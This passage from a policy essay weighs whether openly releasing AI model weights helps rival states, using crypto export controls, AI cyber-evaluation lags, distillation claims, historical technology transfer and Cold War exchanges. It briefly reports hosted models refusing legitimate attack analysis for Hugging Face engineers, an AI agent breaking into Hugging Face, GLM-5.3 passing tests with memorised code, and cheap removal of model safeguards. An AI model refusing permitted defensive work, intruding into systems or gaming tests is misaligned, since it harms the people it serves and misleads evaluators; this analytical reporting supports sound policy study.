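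The export controls' longest-lasting harm came to light fifteen years after liberalisation. Web servers had kept the old export options to work with old foreign browsers, and nobody had removed them. In March 2015 a team led from the French research institute INRIA disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the same network altered a browser's opening message so that it requested export-grade encryption. The server sent back a 512-bit key of the kind the rules had once allowed, and many browsers wrongly accepted it. Breaking such a key took under half a day and about $100 of rented computing, after which the attacker could read and change the traffic. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as was the NSA's website.

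Two months later an overlapping team disclosed Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, not just in browsers. It forced connections to use a 512-bit version of another method of agreeing keys. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same published number in their calculations, so after one week of computation on that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. The flaw exposed ordinary users in every country, including the United States, and by 2015 the controls no longer protected any secret that could offset that harm.

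### Easy to copy, hard to make

Weights are as easy to copy as encryption programs but harder to recreate independently. Netscape published the specification for its encrypted connections, and in 1995 Eric Young, an Australian programmer, wrote a free version that grew into OpenSSL, which much of the web came to use. A lone programmer could not recreate the weights of Kimi K3 from a specification. Matching a frontier model takes data, an experienced team and a great deal of computing power, and computing power is concentrated. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75 percent of the world's computing power, and a count of significant AI models developed last year that lists 59 from the United States, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain.

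In the model's terms, a rival had dozens of independent ways to get a substitute for restricted encryption, but has only a few for frontier AI. Withholding weights should therefore delay a rival longer than withholding ciphers did. Limits on chip sales might delay it even longer by slowing its training, although, as Commey notes, they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

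Ciphers also stay useful for longer than AI models. A country that has a strong cipher doesn't need to keep looking for a better one, whereas a model that equals the best of last February is already behind. A rival in AI therefore faces a new wait with every generation. If one state publishes each flagship model on the day it is finished, and the rival would otherwise have trailed by six months, the policy removes that six-month delay every time. Repeated releases therefore matter a good deal, even though a single release might hardly matter.

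Restrictions can still misfire as they did in the 1990s. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. They stayed off for 18 days, and Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 on the first day. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, an opinion piece from an American think tank that favours open development, treats the episode as a gift to Chinese developers. They did use it in their publicity, but the piece gives no figures for customers who switched.

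### How soon substitutes arrive now

Public testing gives a rough measure of how long open models take to match closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers 70 short tasks, some suited to a novice with a technical background and others to a specialist with ten years' experience, as well as longer simulated break-ins to company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February. In the simulated break-ins, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the break-ins as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also did little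 to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be a bit shorter.

If the average wait is four to seven months, an American company publishing such a model's weights would have added 22 to 42 percent of the full uplift to China's position six months after publication, and 5 to 18 percent after a year. Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the time a particular actor needs to get a working substitute, and lists that time among the quantities nobody has measured. A state's own laboratories may have a capability months before anyone publishes it.

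For general ability, the wait is similar and has not clearly shrunk. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. That summer, it found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, once estimated an average gap of three months between open and closed models. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months.

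Averages like these can hide a long lag in the abilities that worry governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American institutes ran together on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. One test measured how far models could get towards a working attack on each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged about 76. The final stage of the test was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, although it finished the attack in one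 of ten attempts. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them.

The gap closed faster than those scores implied. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected defenders because it could build complete attacks unaided. Five months later, on September 29, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's new open model, GLM-5.3, had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust unguarded Chinese models. But twelve days earlier, the US government's evaluators had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

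Independent testers put GLM-5.3 somewhat further back than Anthropic's account suggests. The security firm Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the firm's best result for an open model, and that it followed a progression Irregular had seen in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Barry, a researcher at Epoch AI, put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 may also look better in some tests than it would against unfamiliar software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that the model had used code it remembered from training in about 80 percent of the successful runs the firm examined. Closed models do this too, so it distorts the comparison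 between open and closed models less than it distorts the absolute scores.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the company kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and got every gain from post-training, the further training that follows the first long run. Hacking ability grew faster than the developers expected, and the new model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of building attacks. If so, scarce chips protect a lead less well than the comparison with encryption suggests, because Z.ai closed much of the gap in about three months without training a new base model.

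*Model Panic* gives a much shorter estimate. R Street Institute reports that, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code by running many older open models in parallel. This is a good reason not to assume that only one model has a given ability. However, the firms were searching code in which Anthropic had already reported flaws, which is easier than searching code that may have none. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Commey defines a substitute for one specified ability at a time, and a model may be adequate for finding flaws but useless for breaking in.

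A five-month delay can still be useful. The defenders Anthropic selected used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, though finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the repair. Commey calculates how often defenders would install their protection before adversaries find a substitute for the withheld model. If both take equally long on average, defenders come first half the time, however long the developer withholds the model. If adversaries are eight times as fast, defenders come first one time in nine.

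All these figures measure how quickly Chinese developers match American closed models, because the leading open models are Chinese. They suggest that openly releasing an American flagship model would move Chinese laboratories ahead by roughly half a year, and by more for the hardest skills.

How long Americans would wait for an equivalent to a Chinese release depends on who needs it. The best American laboratories don't need Chinese models, but Americans who want to run a strong model on their own machines may have few alternatives. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported in November 2026 that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when an AI agent broke into its systems. Its engineers asked hosted commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models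 refused because the material looked like hacking. The engineers finished the analysis on their own copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Commey points out that nobody ran the same analysis on other models, so it is unclear whether a smaller American open model would have done as well.

### Distillation, and the Chinese replies

American companies and politicians say China's wait is short partly because of what it gets from America. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.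 The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms help to supply the data used to train Chinese models, so not all of the transfer is covert.

Chinese companies and officials have denied some of these accusations and not responded to others. DeepSeek's researchers told referees for *Nature*, which published their paper on R1 in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that its base model had trained on web pages, which by then contained plenty of text written by other AI systems. Chinese officials have called the wider accusations groundless. Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment on the claim about GLM-5.2.

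An American firm's account logs can show that somebody collected millions of answers, but not how much those answers improved the resulting model, which is what matters for how long the rival would otherwise have waited. A model's strengths and weaknesses offer a clue. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building attacks. This is plausible, since a copier can't learn to write attacks from a hosted model that refuses to write them. For the same reason, GLM-5.3's gains are harder to explain by copying, and Z.ai credits its own post-training. But a developer would also use another model's answers during post-training, so Z.ai's account doesn't rule out distillation.

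Distillation counts as a route to a substitute whether or not it is theft. How much a government could lengthen the wait for a substitute depends on how much distillation shortens it. If distillation is the fastest route, stopping it could lengthen China's lag well beyond seven months, and American releases would then give away more than they do now. If Chinese laboratories would be nearly as quick without it, stopping it would gain little. All the measurements come from a period in which American firms kept their weights private and sold access to their models. The 18 days in June did not test what would happen without that access, because other American models stayed on sale throughout.

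## How much a rival can do with what it receives: studies of technology transfer

Getting a technology early helps a rival only if the rival can use it. The second premise of the case against one-sided release is that the rival can. Both sides of the argument tend to take this for granted, but scholars of technology transfer have often found that recipients of the same patents or machines end up with very different results.

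### Skills that documents leave out

In "Absorptive Capacity" (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term for a firm's ability to recognize valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know about related subjects, so a firm does research partly to understand research done elsewhere. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may therefore fall further behind, because it may lose the ability to tell which new discoveries matter.

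Some know-how is hard to transfer. People pass on this tacit knowledge through practice and personal contact, often because nobody has managed to write it down. The best-known study, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), drew on interviews with designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The basic physics was public, and the laboratories had computer programs that simulated explosions. But no program captured everything, so designers had to judge which simplifications were safe. They learned to do this over years, by working with older designers and seeing how tests turned out.

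Later bomb-makers took longer than the Americans, who needed about three years, which suggests that documents were not enough. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos, but still took four years from the start of its crash programme in August 1945. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but took more than five years from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb. Both countries also had to build reactors and find uranium, so missing skills explain only some of that time. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for a generation, the skill might die out, and a state that wanted the bomb would have to partly reinvent it.

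In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in the United States asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory found credible. This suggests that a rival could design a weapon without much tacit knowledge. But the physicists never had to build the bomb, and much of the tacit knowledge may lie in manufacture and testing.

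Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli applied the argument to China in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (*International Security*, 2019). Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships within a few years. China has found the F-22, an American stealth fighter, much harder to match, even though Chinese hackers stole data on American aircraft. Gilli and Gilli blame the complexity of modern fighters, whose parts interact in ways that drawings don't reveal. Experience with civilian products also helps less than it did before the First World War. China's rival fighter, the J-20, first flew 14 years after the F-22 and entered service with Russian engines. China has since replaced them with its own, so the missing skills only delayed it.

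On this evidence, AI looks more like the Dreadnought. Chinese laboratories' models trail the best American ones by only months, and so small a gap would be hard to explain if those laboratories lacked the skills to use what they learn from abroad.

### Patents without the chemists

Before the First World War, Germany led the world in organic chemistry, the science behind dyes and many drugs. In 1918 the United States confiscated all enemy-owned patents, and a new body, the Chemical Foundation, sold cheap licences to American firms. The government took 4,706 German patents and firms licensed 1,246 of them, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

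*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used the episode to test whether access to foreign inventions helps a country invent. The study sorted 128,953 American chemical patents granted between 1875 and 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields. American firms had licensed at least one confiscated patent in 336 of these fields, and patenting by Americans rose about 20 percent more there than in the others.

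Access to confiscated German patents took eight or nine years to have its full effect. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from the confiscated German patent. The German firm BASF had left vital details out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to copy it. Du Pont, the American chemical company, received indigo-making know-how from a British firm that had bought a confiscated German plant, but still struggled for several years. Practice seems to have mattered more than access alone. A licence that Du Pont held itself raised its later patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another firm.

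Firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked this by looking at French inventors, who could not get licences, and found no similar rise. The result was weaker when they counted each patent only in its main field. The rise was then 8 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, although each additional licence still had a clear effect. Patent counts also don't measure how much stronger the American chemical industry became.

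The Germans lost royalties and exclusive rights, but they were patenting in the United States again within a few years. Baten, Bianchi and Moser later studied invention in Germany itself and found that it rose by about 28 percent in the fields where Americans had taken licences, perhaps because competition spurred the German firms. The Americans' gain does not seem to have reduced German invention.

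### Soviet machines, with and without Soviet teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build industries by copying Soviet factories. It planned to send each plant modern machinery, then experts to train the plant's engineers, supervisors and technicians. Deliveries ran late, the two governments quarrelled, and in July 1960 Moscow abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped the shipments. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the 304 steel plants in the programme for four decades. When the aid stopped, 98 of them had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

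Which plants received Soviet equipment and training depended largely on accidents. Planners intended to build the same blast-furnace plant at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan. Soviet factories shipped two furnaces in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts then trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. Clark, a specialist in both countries' steel industries, visited in the early 1960s. He found that Baotou was producing high-quality steel, Tangshan's workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping much of their output, and Taiyuan was still using old equipment.

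For about six years, plants that received only machines did better than plants that received nothing. The advantage then shrank and had disappeared after 20 years. Plants that also received training pulled ahead of the machine-only plants by about 20 percent within 20 years and by about 50 percent after 40. The trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced the Soviet equipment when it became obsolete. Their suppliers and customers improved too, but those of the machine-only plants did not.

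The data come from reports that plants filed in a command economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li reply that the reports were for internal use and that the factories that bought the steel could check the quantities. The three groups of plants also looked similar before the transfers began. The results are strong evidence about steel in a poor, isolated country, but a Chinese AI laboratory in 2026 already has the trained engineers that Tangshan lacked.

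When Soviet aid stopped, China lost more than the Soviet Union did, at least in steel, because Chinese plants were still waiting for machines and teachers. China kept what the Soviet experts had already taught, even after Moscow called them home. Giorcelli and Li do not estimate how much the Soviet Union lost by helping a future rival.

### Technology in exchange for a market

China later obtained technology by requiring foreign companies to share it in return for access to Chinese customers, a policy economists call quid pro quo. Thomas Holmes, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott studied it in "Quid Pro Quo" (2015) with a mathematical model of several economies. They used Chinese patents to justify their assumptions about the deals, and data on foreign investment to estimate the model's main quantities. They concluded that the policy significantly affected innovation and welfare around the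 world. Their result doesn't show who learned what, and it depends on their assumptions because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues studied the Chinese car industry in a paper first circulated in 2020. Foreign carmakers had to form joint ventures with Chinese companies, which also made cars under their own brands. If knowledge passed between the partners, a Chinese company's own cars should have the same strengths as the joint venture's. For example, a company whose foreign partner made excellent engines should improve its engines more than its air conditioning. Bai and colleagues found this pattern.

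They also found that much of the knowledge travelled through workers who changed jobs and through shared parts suppliers, neither of which depended on ownership ties. Those ties explained only a modest part of the improvement in Chinese cars. So China would probably have learned a good deal from the foreign factories there without requiring foreign firms to share. Similar strengths in Chinese and foreign cars are indirect evidence of learning, but the records of job moves and suppliers support it.

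Together, the two studies suggest that China gained, but neither shows that the foreign companies lost overall. The companies had access to a huge market, which was why they agreed to the deal.

### When contact stops

The First World War provides a test of whether losing access to foreign knowledge hurts science. The war cut German and Austrian scientists off from those in Britain, France and later the United States, and an Allied boycott then kept them out of many international conferences until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on new journals to see how long they took to arrive. A German chemistry journal that used to take 26 days took about 500 in 1917. Scientists' citations of recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of work from home. Citations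 of enemy work from before the war did not fall in the same way, so the scientists had probably not seen the newer research.

Iaria and colleagues then compared 8,734 university scientists by how much their field in their country had relied on the other camp's best research. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had not, and after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, lost about 55 percent of their output compared with a field that had cited only frontier work from home. Losing access to the top 1 percent of papers reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 percent. The pattern held after controlling for two other wartime disruptions, deaths and fighting on home soil, and it also appeared within the United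 States alone.

The study shows that the loss depended on how much a field had relied on the other side's best work, which varied within each camp. It does not calculate which camp lost more. In AI, too, a break in contact would probably do the most harm to the laboratories that learn most from their rival's newest research, whichever country they are in.

The present split between American and Chinese science is much milder, since journals still circulate between the two countries. Political hostility grew from about 2016. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which prosecuted researchers it suspected of passing technology to China. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that technical research collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, although the United States is still China's largest research partner.

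Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that US-China tensions hurt American science more than Chinese science. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive, and 10 percent more of them stopped publishing. Ethnically Chinese students were 15 percent less likely to start an American doctorate. Chinese scientists cited recent American work less, but researchers in China who had relied on American science published about as much as before. Flynn and colleagues think fear and perceived hostility explain the losses better than formal rules do. They inferred ethnicity from names, which misclassifies some people.

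However, a count of papers can miss a fall in their quality. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors* that the China Initiative lowered the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. The average quality of their co-authors also fell. So China may have kept up its output but lost some of its best work. Nobody has measured the American and Chinese losses on a single scale, but the American loss is better documented.

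Two studies covered only the American side. Jia, Roberts and colleagues, in *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, followed more than 102,000 life scientists. Those with past Chinese collaborators became less productive than those with other foreign collaborators. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who had other foreign ones. The first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year, and 92 percent of them were still publishing at the end of 2021, compared with 95 percent of the others. Neither study shows whether the US or China lost more, but they show that a country can damage its own research by restricting contact with a rival.

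China depends less on American science than it used to. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matched technical phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier scientific papers. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1 percent of the matches and American papers for 32 percent. By 2025, the Chinese share was 26 percent and the American share was 17 percent. Among phrases less than ten years old, 46 percent had first appeared in a Chinese paper and 12 percent in an American one. AI patents matched more Chinese papers than American ones, but American papers kept a small lead in high-performance computing, biotechnology and quantum technology.

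A shared phrase doesn't prove that the inventor learned the idea from that paper. China also publishes far more papers than it did in 2000, which raises its share even if inventors read the same things as before. Among phrases more than ten years old, 41 percent originated in the United States and only 3 percent in China, so Chinese invention still draws on many older American ideas, which China would keep even if it were cut off from new ones.

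Restrictions may not affect the research they target. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell across all 27 subject categories after 2018. If security rules had been the main cause, the share should have fallen mostly in sensitive fields. Wagner thinks the broad decline is consistent with China's effort to build up its own research.

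### What kind of transfer a weight file is

A rival that downloads a model's weights avoids much of the trouble that American chemists and Chinese steelworkers had. The weights already contain the results of the developer's skill, so the model works as well in Beijing as in California, without anyone from the developer coming to teach. The user still needs competent engineers, but free software handles much of the process of running a model.

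The user also needs chips. NVIDIA's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take 20 of them to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, not counting the memory needed for the text it is working on. An army or a large company can easily afford that. Serving millions of people takes many thousands of chips, so a country short of chips can use a downloaded model for its most important work long before it can use it everywhere.

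A country that receives a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, which takes far more computing power than answering a single user's questions. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), by an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares the largest 2025 training runs in the United States and China for which there are public figures. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Publishing Grok 4's weights would have given Chinese laboratories a model that they would have struggled to train themselves. More computation doesn't guarantee a proportionally better model, and Chinese laboratories have done well with less. But a country with skilled people and too few chips gains more from a rival's weights than a country with plenty of both.

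A rival learns much less from weights about how to make the next model. Luong writes that developers guard their training know-how, computing system design and data mix as trade secrets. These secrets include AI's tacit knowledge and some things that developers could write down but prefer not to. Papers and technical reports contain some of this knowledge, and engineers who change employers pass on more.

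A laboratory that holds a model's weights can still learn from them by using the model as a teacher for distillation, without paying for each answer or risking a ban. It also sees the probability the model gives to every possible next fragment of text, which is more informative than the chosen words alone. A model that writes good code can also help the recipient's engineers build their own models. A transferred furnace could not help its recipient in this way, though nobody has measured how much the model's help is worth.

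Reuters reported in November 2024 that six researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions for intelligence work and operational decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce it against people who already had the model.

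The researchers clearly had the skill to use the weights, which supports the premise that a rival can adapt what it receives. But it is doubtful that China's army gained much from Llama. Meta called the model outdated, and Joelle Pineau, one of its research leaders, said that 100,000 records was tiny compared with what developers normally train on. No public evidence shows that soldiers used ChatBIT. Chinese developers had also published comparable models of their own by then, and DeepSeek was the model that came up most often when Reuters reviewed Chinese military tenders in 2025.

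American companies also build products on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 when it built its Composer 2 model in 2026. A Cursor employee said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the finished model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Anysphere avoided the cost of training a base model and did not share its improvements.

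The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner questioned both companies and the delivery firm DoorDash, and found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. They also warned that anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Removing a model's safeguards therefore takes much less absorptive capacity than improving the model.

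These examples don't show a large gain in American power relative to China. Airbnb could have paid for an American model, and its customer service has little to do with national strength. Cursor is a stronger example, because a better programming tool helps other American firms write software, but American companies sell good programming models too.

The table compares weights with the older kinds of transfer.

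| What the recipient gets | Is it useful at once? | What else does it need? | Does it help to make the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents and papers | Rarely | Skilled staff, equipment and practice | Yes, after some years |
| Machines | Yes, but poorly without training | Trained operators and spare parts | Very little |
| Training from experts | Yes, if the equipment is there | Equipment | Yes, for decades |
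| Model weights | Yes | Chips and some engineers | A little |

Model weights most resemble machines, though anyone can copy and adapt them cheaply. Soviet machines supplied without training gave their recipients an advantage for less than 20 years, and a single set of weights goes out of date much faster. Repeated releases can keep a recipient supplied with good models without teaching it to make them.

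The second premise therefore holds more firmly for American releases than for Chinese ones. China has the engineers to adapt a flagship American model but lacks the computing power used to train it. The leading American laboratories have little use for a flagship Chinese model, though smaller American firms can build on one. A government that fears what a rival's army or hackers could do this year has reason to worry about released weights. If it fears the rival's next model, it should pay more attention to training methods and to where engineers go. In that case, the United States' loss of Chinese students and researchers is a bigger concern than most downloads.

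## Cold War scientific exchange: what the more open side lost and gained

The third premise is that the more open side receives less of value than it gives away. The longest record for testing this is the exchange of students and scientists between the United States and the Soviet Union, which lasted three decades while the two countries prepared for war with each other. American universities were open to nearly everyone, while the Soviet government decided who could travel, what they could talk about and which laboratories foreigners could enter. If one-sided openness between rivals leaves the more open side worse off, the losses should show up in this record.

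### Equal numbers, unequal contents

On January 27, 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. Historians call it the Lacy-Zarubin agreement, after its negotiators, the American diplomat William Lacy and the Soviet ambassador Georgy Zarubin. Richmond (2009), a retired diplomat who worked on the exchanges, writes that President Eisenhower had hoped to invite 10,000 Soviet students at American expense, without demanding that Moscow do the same. But the Soviet government would open its universities only under a formal agreement, and the two sides settled on equal quotas.

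The United States and the Soviet Union renewed their exchange agreement about every two years, and in 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev extended it to the end of the decade. Between 1972 and 1974 the two countries also signed twelve agreements on exchange and joint research, in fields such as space, medicine and atomic energy. The main agreement lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev revived it in Geneva in November 1985.

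The quotas kept the exchanges nearly equal in number, as the negotiators intended. The oldest programme, which the International Research and Exchanges Board, a non-government American body, came to run, exchanged 1,742 Americans and 1,770 Soviets between 1958 and 1983. The programme centred on graduate students and young faculty, but the totals also include other scholars. The figures come from a hostile source, the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), by Mikhail Tsypkin, a specialist on the Soviet Union.

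American and Soviet exchange participants mostly studied different subjects. Byrnes (1976) reports in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that about 80 percent of the Americans specialised in Russian studies, mostly history, literature and politics. In 1969–70 all 29 Soviet participants were scientists, and two years later 31 of 34 were scientists or engineers. Byrnes, an Indiana University historian who had led the committee of American universities that ran the programme in the 1960s, called the arrangement "a primitive form of barter", in which negotiators weighed access to a laboratory against access to a library.

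Access was also unequal. Americans mostly had to live in Moscow or Leningrad. Soviet officials rejected some qualified candidates because they disliked the research subject, and other Americans moved to safer topics or left the field. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told Congress in 1978 that when Americans invited particular Soviet scientists, Soviet officials regularly offered someone else. The 1972 agreement on science and technology drew about 150 people to working groups in 1973 alone, but three years after the signing only one American scientist had begun research in the Soviet Union under it.

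An equal quota could also favour the American side. Eight American exhibitions toured the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1967 and drew 4.8 million visitors, while eight Soviet exhibitions in the United States drew 952,000. Soviet citizens had few other chances to see American life, so each American exhibition was worth more to Washington than a Soviet one was to Moscow.

A rule of equal numbers also lets the less willing side set the size of the exchange. From 1958 to 1975 only about a thousand Soviet scholars came, a tenth of the number Eisenhower had proposed. In most of those years the United States had more students from Iceland than from the Soviet Union. If Eisenhower was right that Soviet students would go home changed, the rule deprived the United States of most of the benefit. The small group that arrived in 1958 gives some support to both Eisenhower and his critics. Its members at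 Columbia University included Alexander Yakovlev, who became Gorbachev's adviser and a chief architect of his policy of openness, and Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer who later ran the agency's foreign counterintelligence.

### What came back

In 1955 only about a dozen American scholars had lived and studied in the Soviet Union. Twenty years later there were hundreds, and they taught others about the country. Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, said in 1983 that the exchanges helped supply the intelligence agencies and the Foreign Service with people who knew Soviet society firsthand. American scientists learned something about hypertension, immunology and blood diseases. They also came home with a realistic idea of the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet science, which was useful to a government that had to guess at Soviet military power.

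Byrnes thought the Soviet Union had learned a good deal more science than it shared, citing polio vaccines, econometrics, electronics, oil drilling and biochemistry. But he also thought the exchanges caused trouble for Soviet leaders, who, he wrote, wanted "a fire that will not burn". The scientists who benefited most from foreign contact were among the sharpest critics of Soviet restrictions on travel and information, and they worked in the fields the government cared about most.

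It's hard to say how much of this to credit to the exchanges. Byrnes found that the number of people exchanged followed political relations with a lag of about two years, so the exchanges were more clearly a result of good relations than a cause of them. He had also spent years of his life on the programme he was describing. Still, both governments kept signing, and each seems to have believed it was getting the better deal. Both could believe this because they wanted different things. The United States was short of people who understood Russia, and the Soviet Union was short of modern laboratory technique.

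Whether the United States got less than it gave depends on what one counts, because it lost in chemistry and engineering but gained knowledge of its rival. The critics' strongest reply was that building weapons requires chemistry and engineering.

### What the Corson panel could see

By 1982 several senior officials thought scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union were a bad bargain. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote that they "in the main, have not been reciprocal". Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to a giant vacuum cleaner. That summer the Defense Department intervened days before an optics conference in San Diego because Soviet and East European visitors were due to attend. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers, although they were unclassified.

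The National Academy of Sciences and its sister academies had already appointed a panel to study the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency briefed the whole panel at the secret level. Six members with the highest clearances then met intelligence officials twice more. They included John Deutch, who later ran the CIA, and James Killian, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser. The panel published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in 1982.

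In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) accepted a senior official's estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services had taken part in about 70 percent of the Soviet Union's acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. They added that most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications, and only "a very small percentage" from exchanges between scientists and students. Some losses had been very serious, but every one that investigators had traced had happened outside universities and open science.

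More information went east than came back. Deutch and colleagues thought this was about what one would expect when one country's science was stronger in most fields, and they did not trace it to Soviet spying. The flow was closer to even when senior scientists met and most uneven among junior visitors. Deutch and colleagues also noted that Americans returning from the Soviet Union had supplied significant intelligence about Soviet military technology.

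These findings support part of the third premise. The United States gave more scientific information than it received. But the panel separated a harmful transfer into four steps: the rival tries to get the information, gets it, absorbs it and becomes militarily stronger as a result. Investigators had plenty of evidence of Soviet attempts and fairly good records of isolated successes, but little evidence of absorption and only fragments about military results. The Soviet Union employed perhaps 100,000 people to sift and distribute unclassified foreign documents, and Deutch and colleagues doubted that this was an effective way to move technology into weapons.

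### The screening system and its limits

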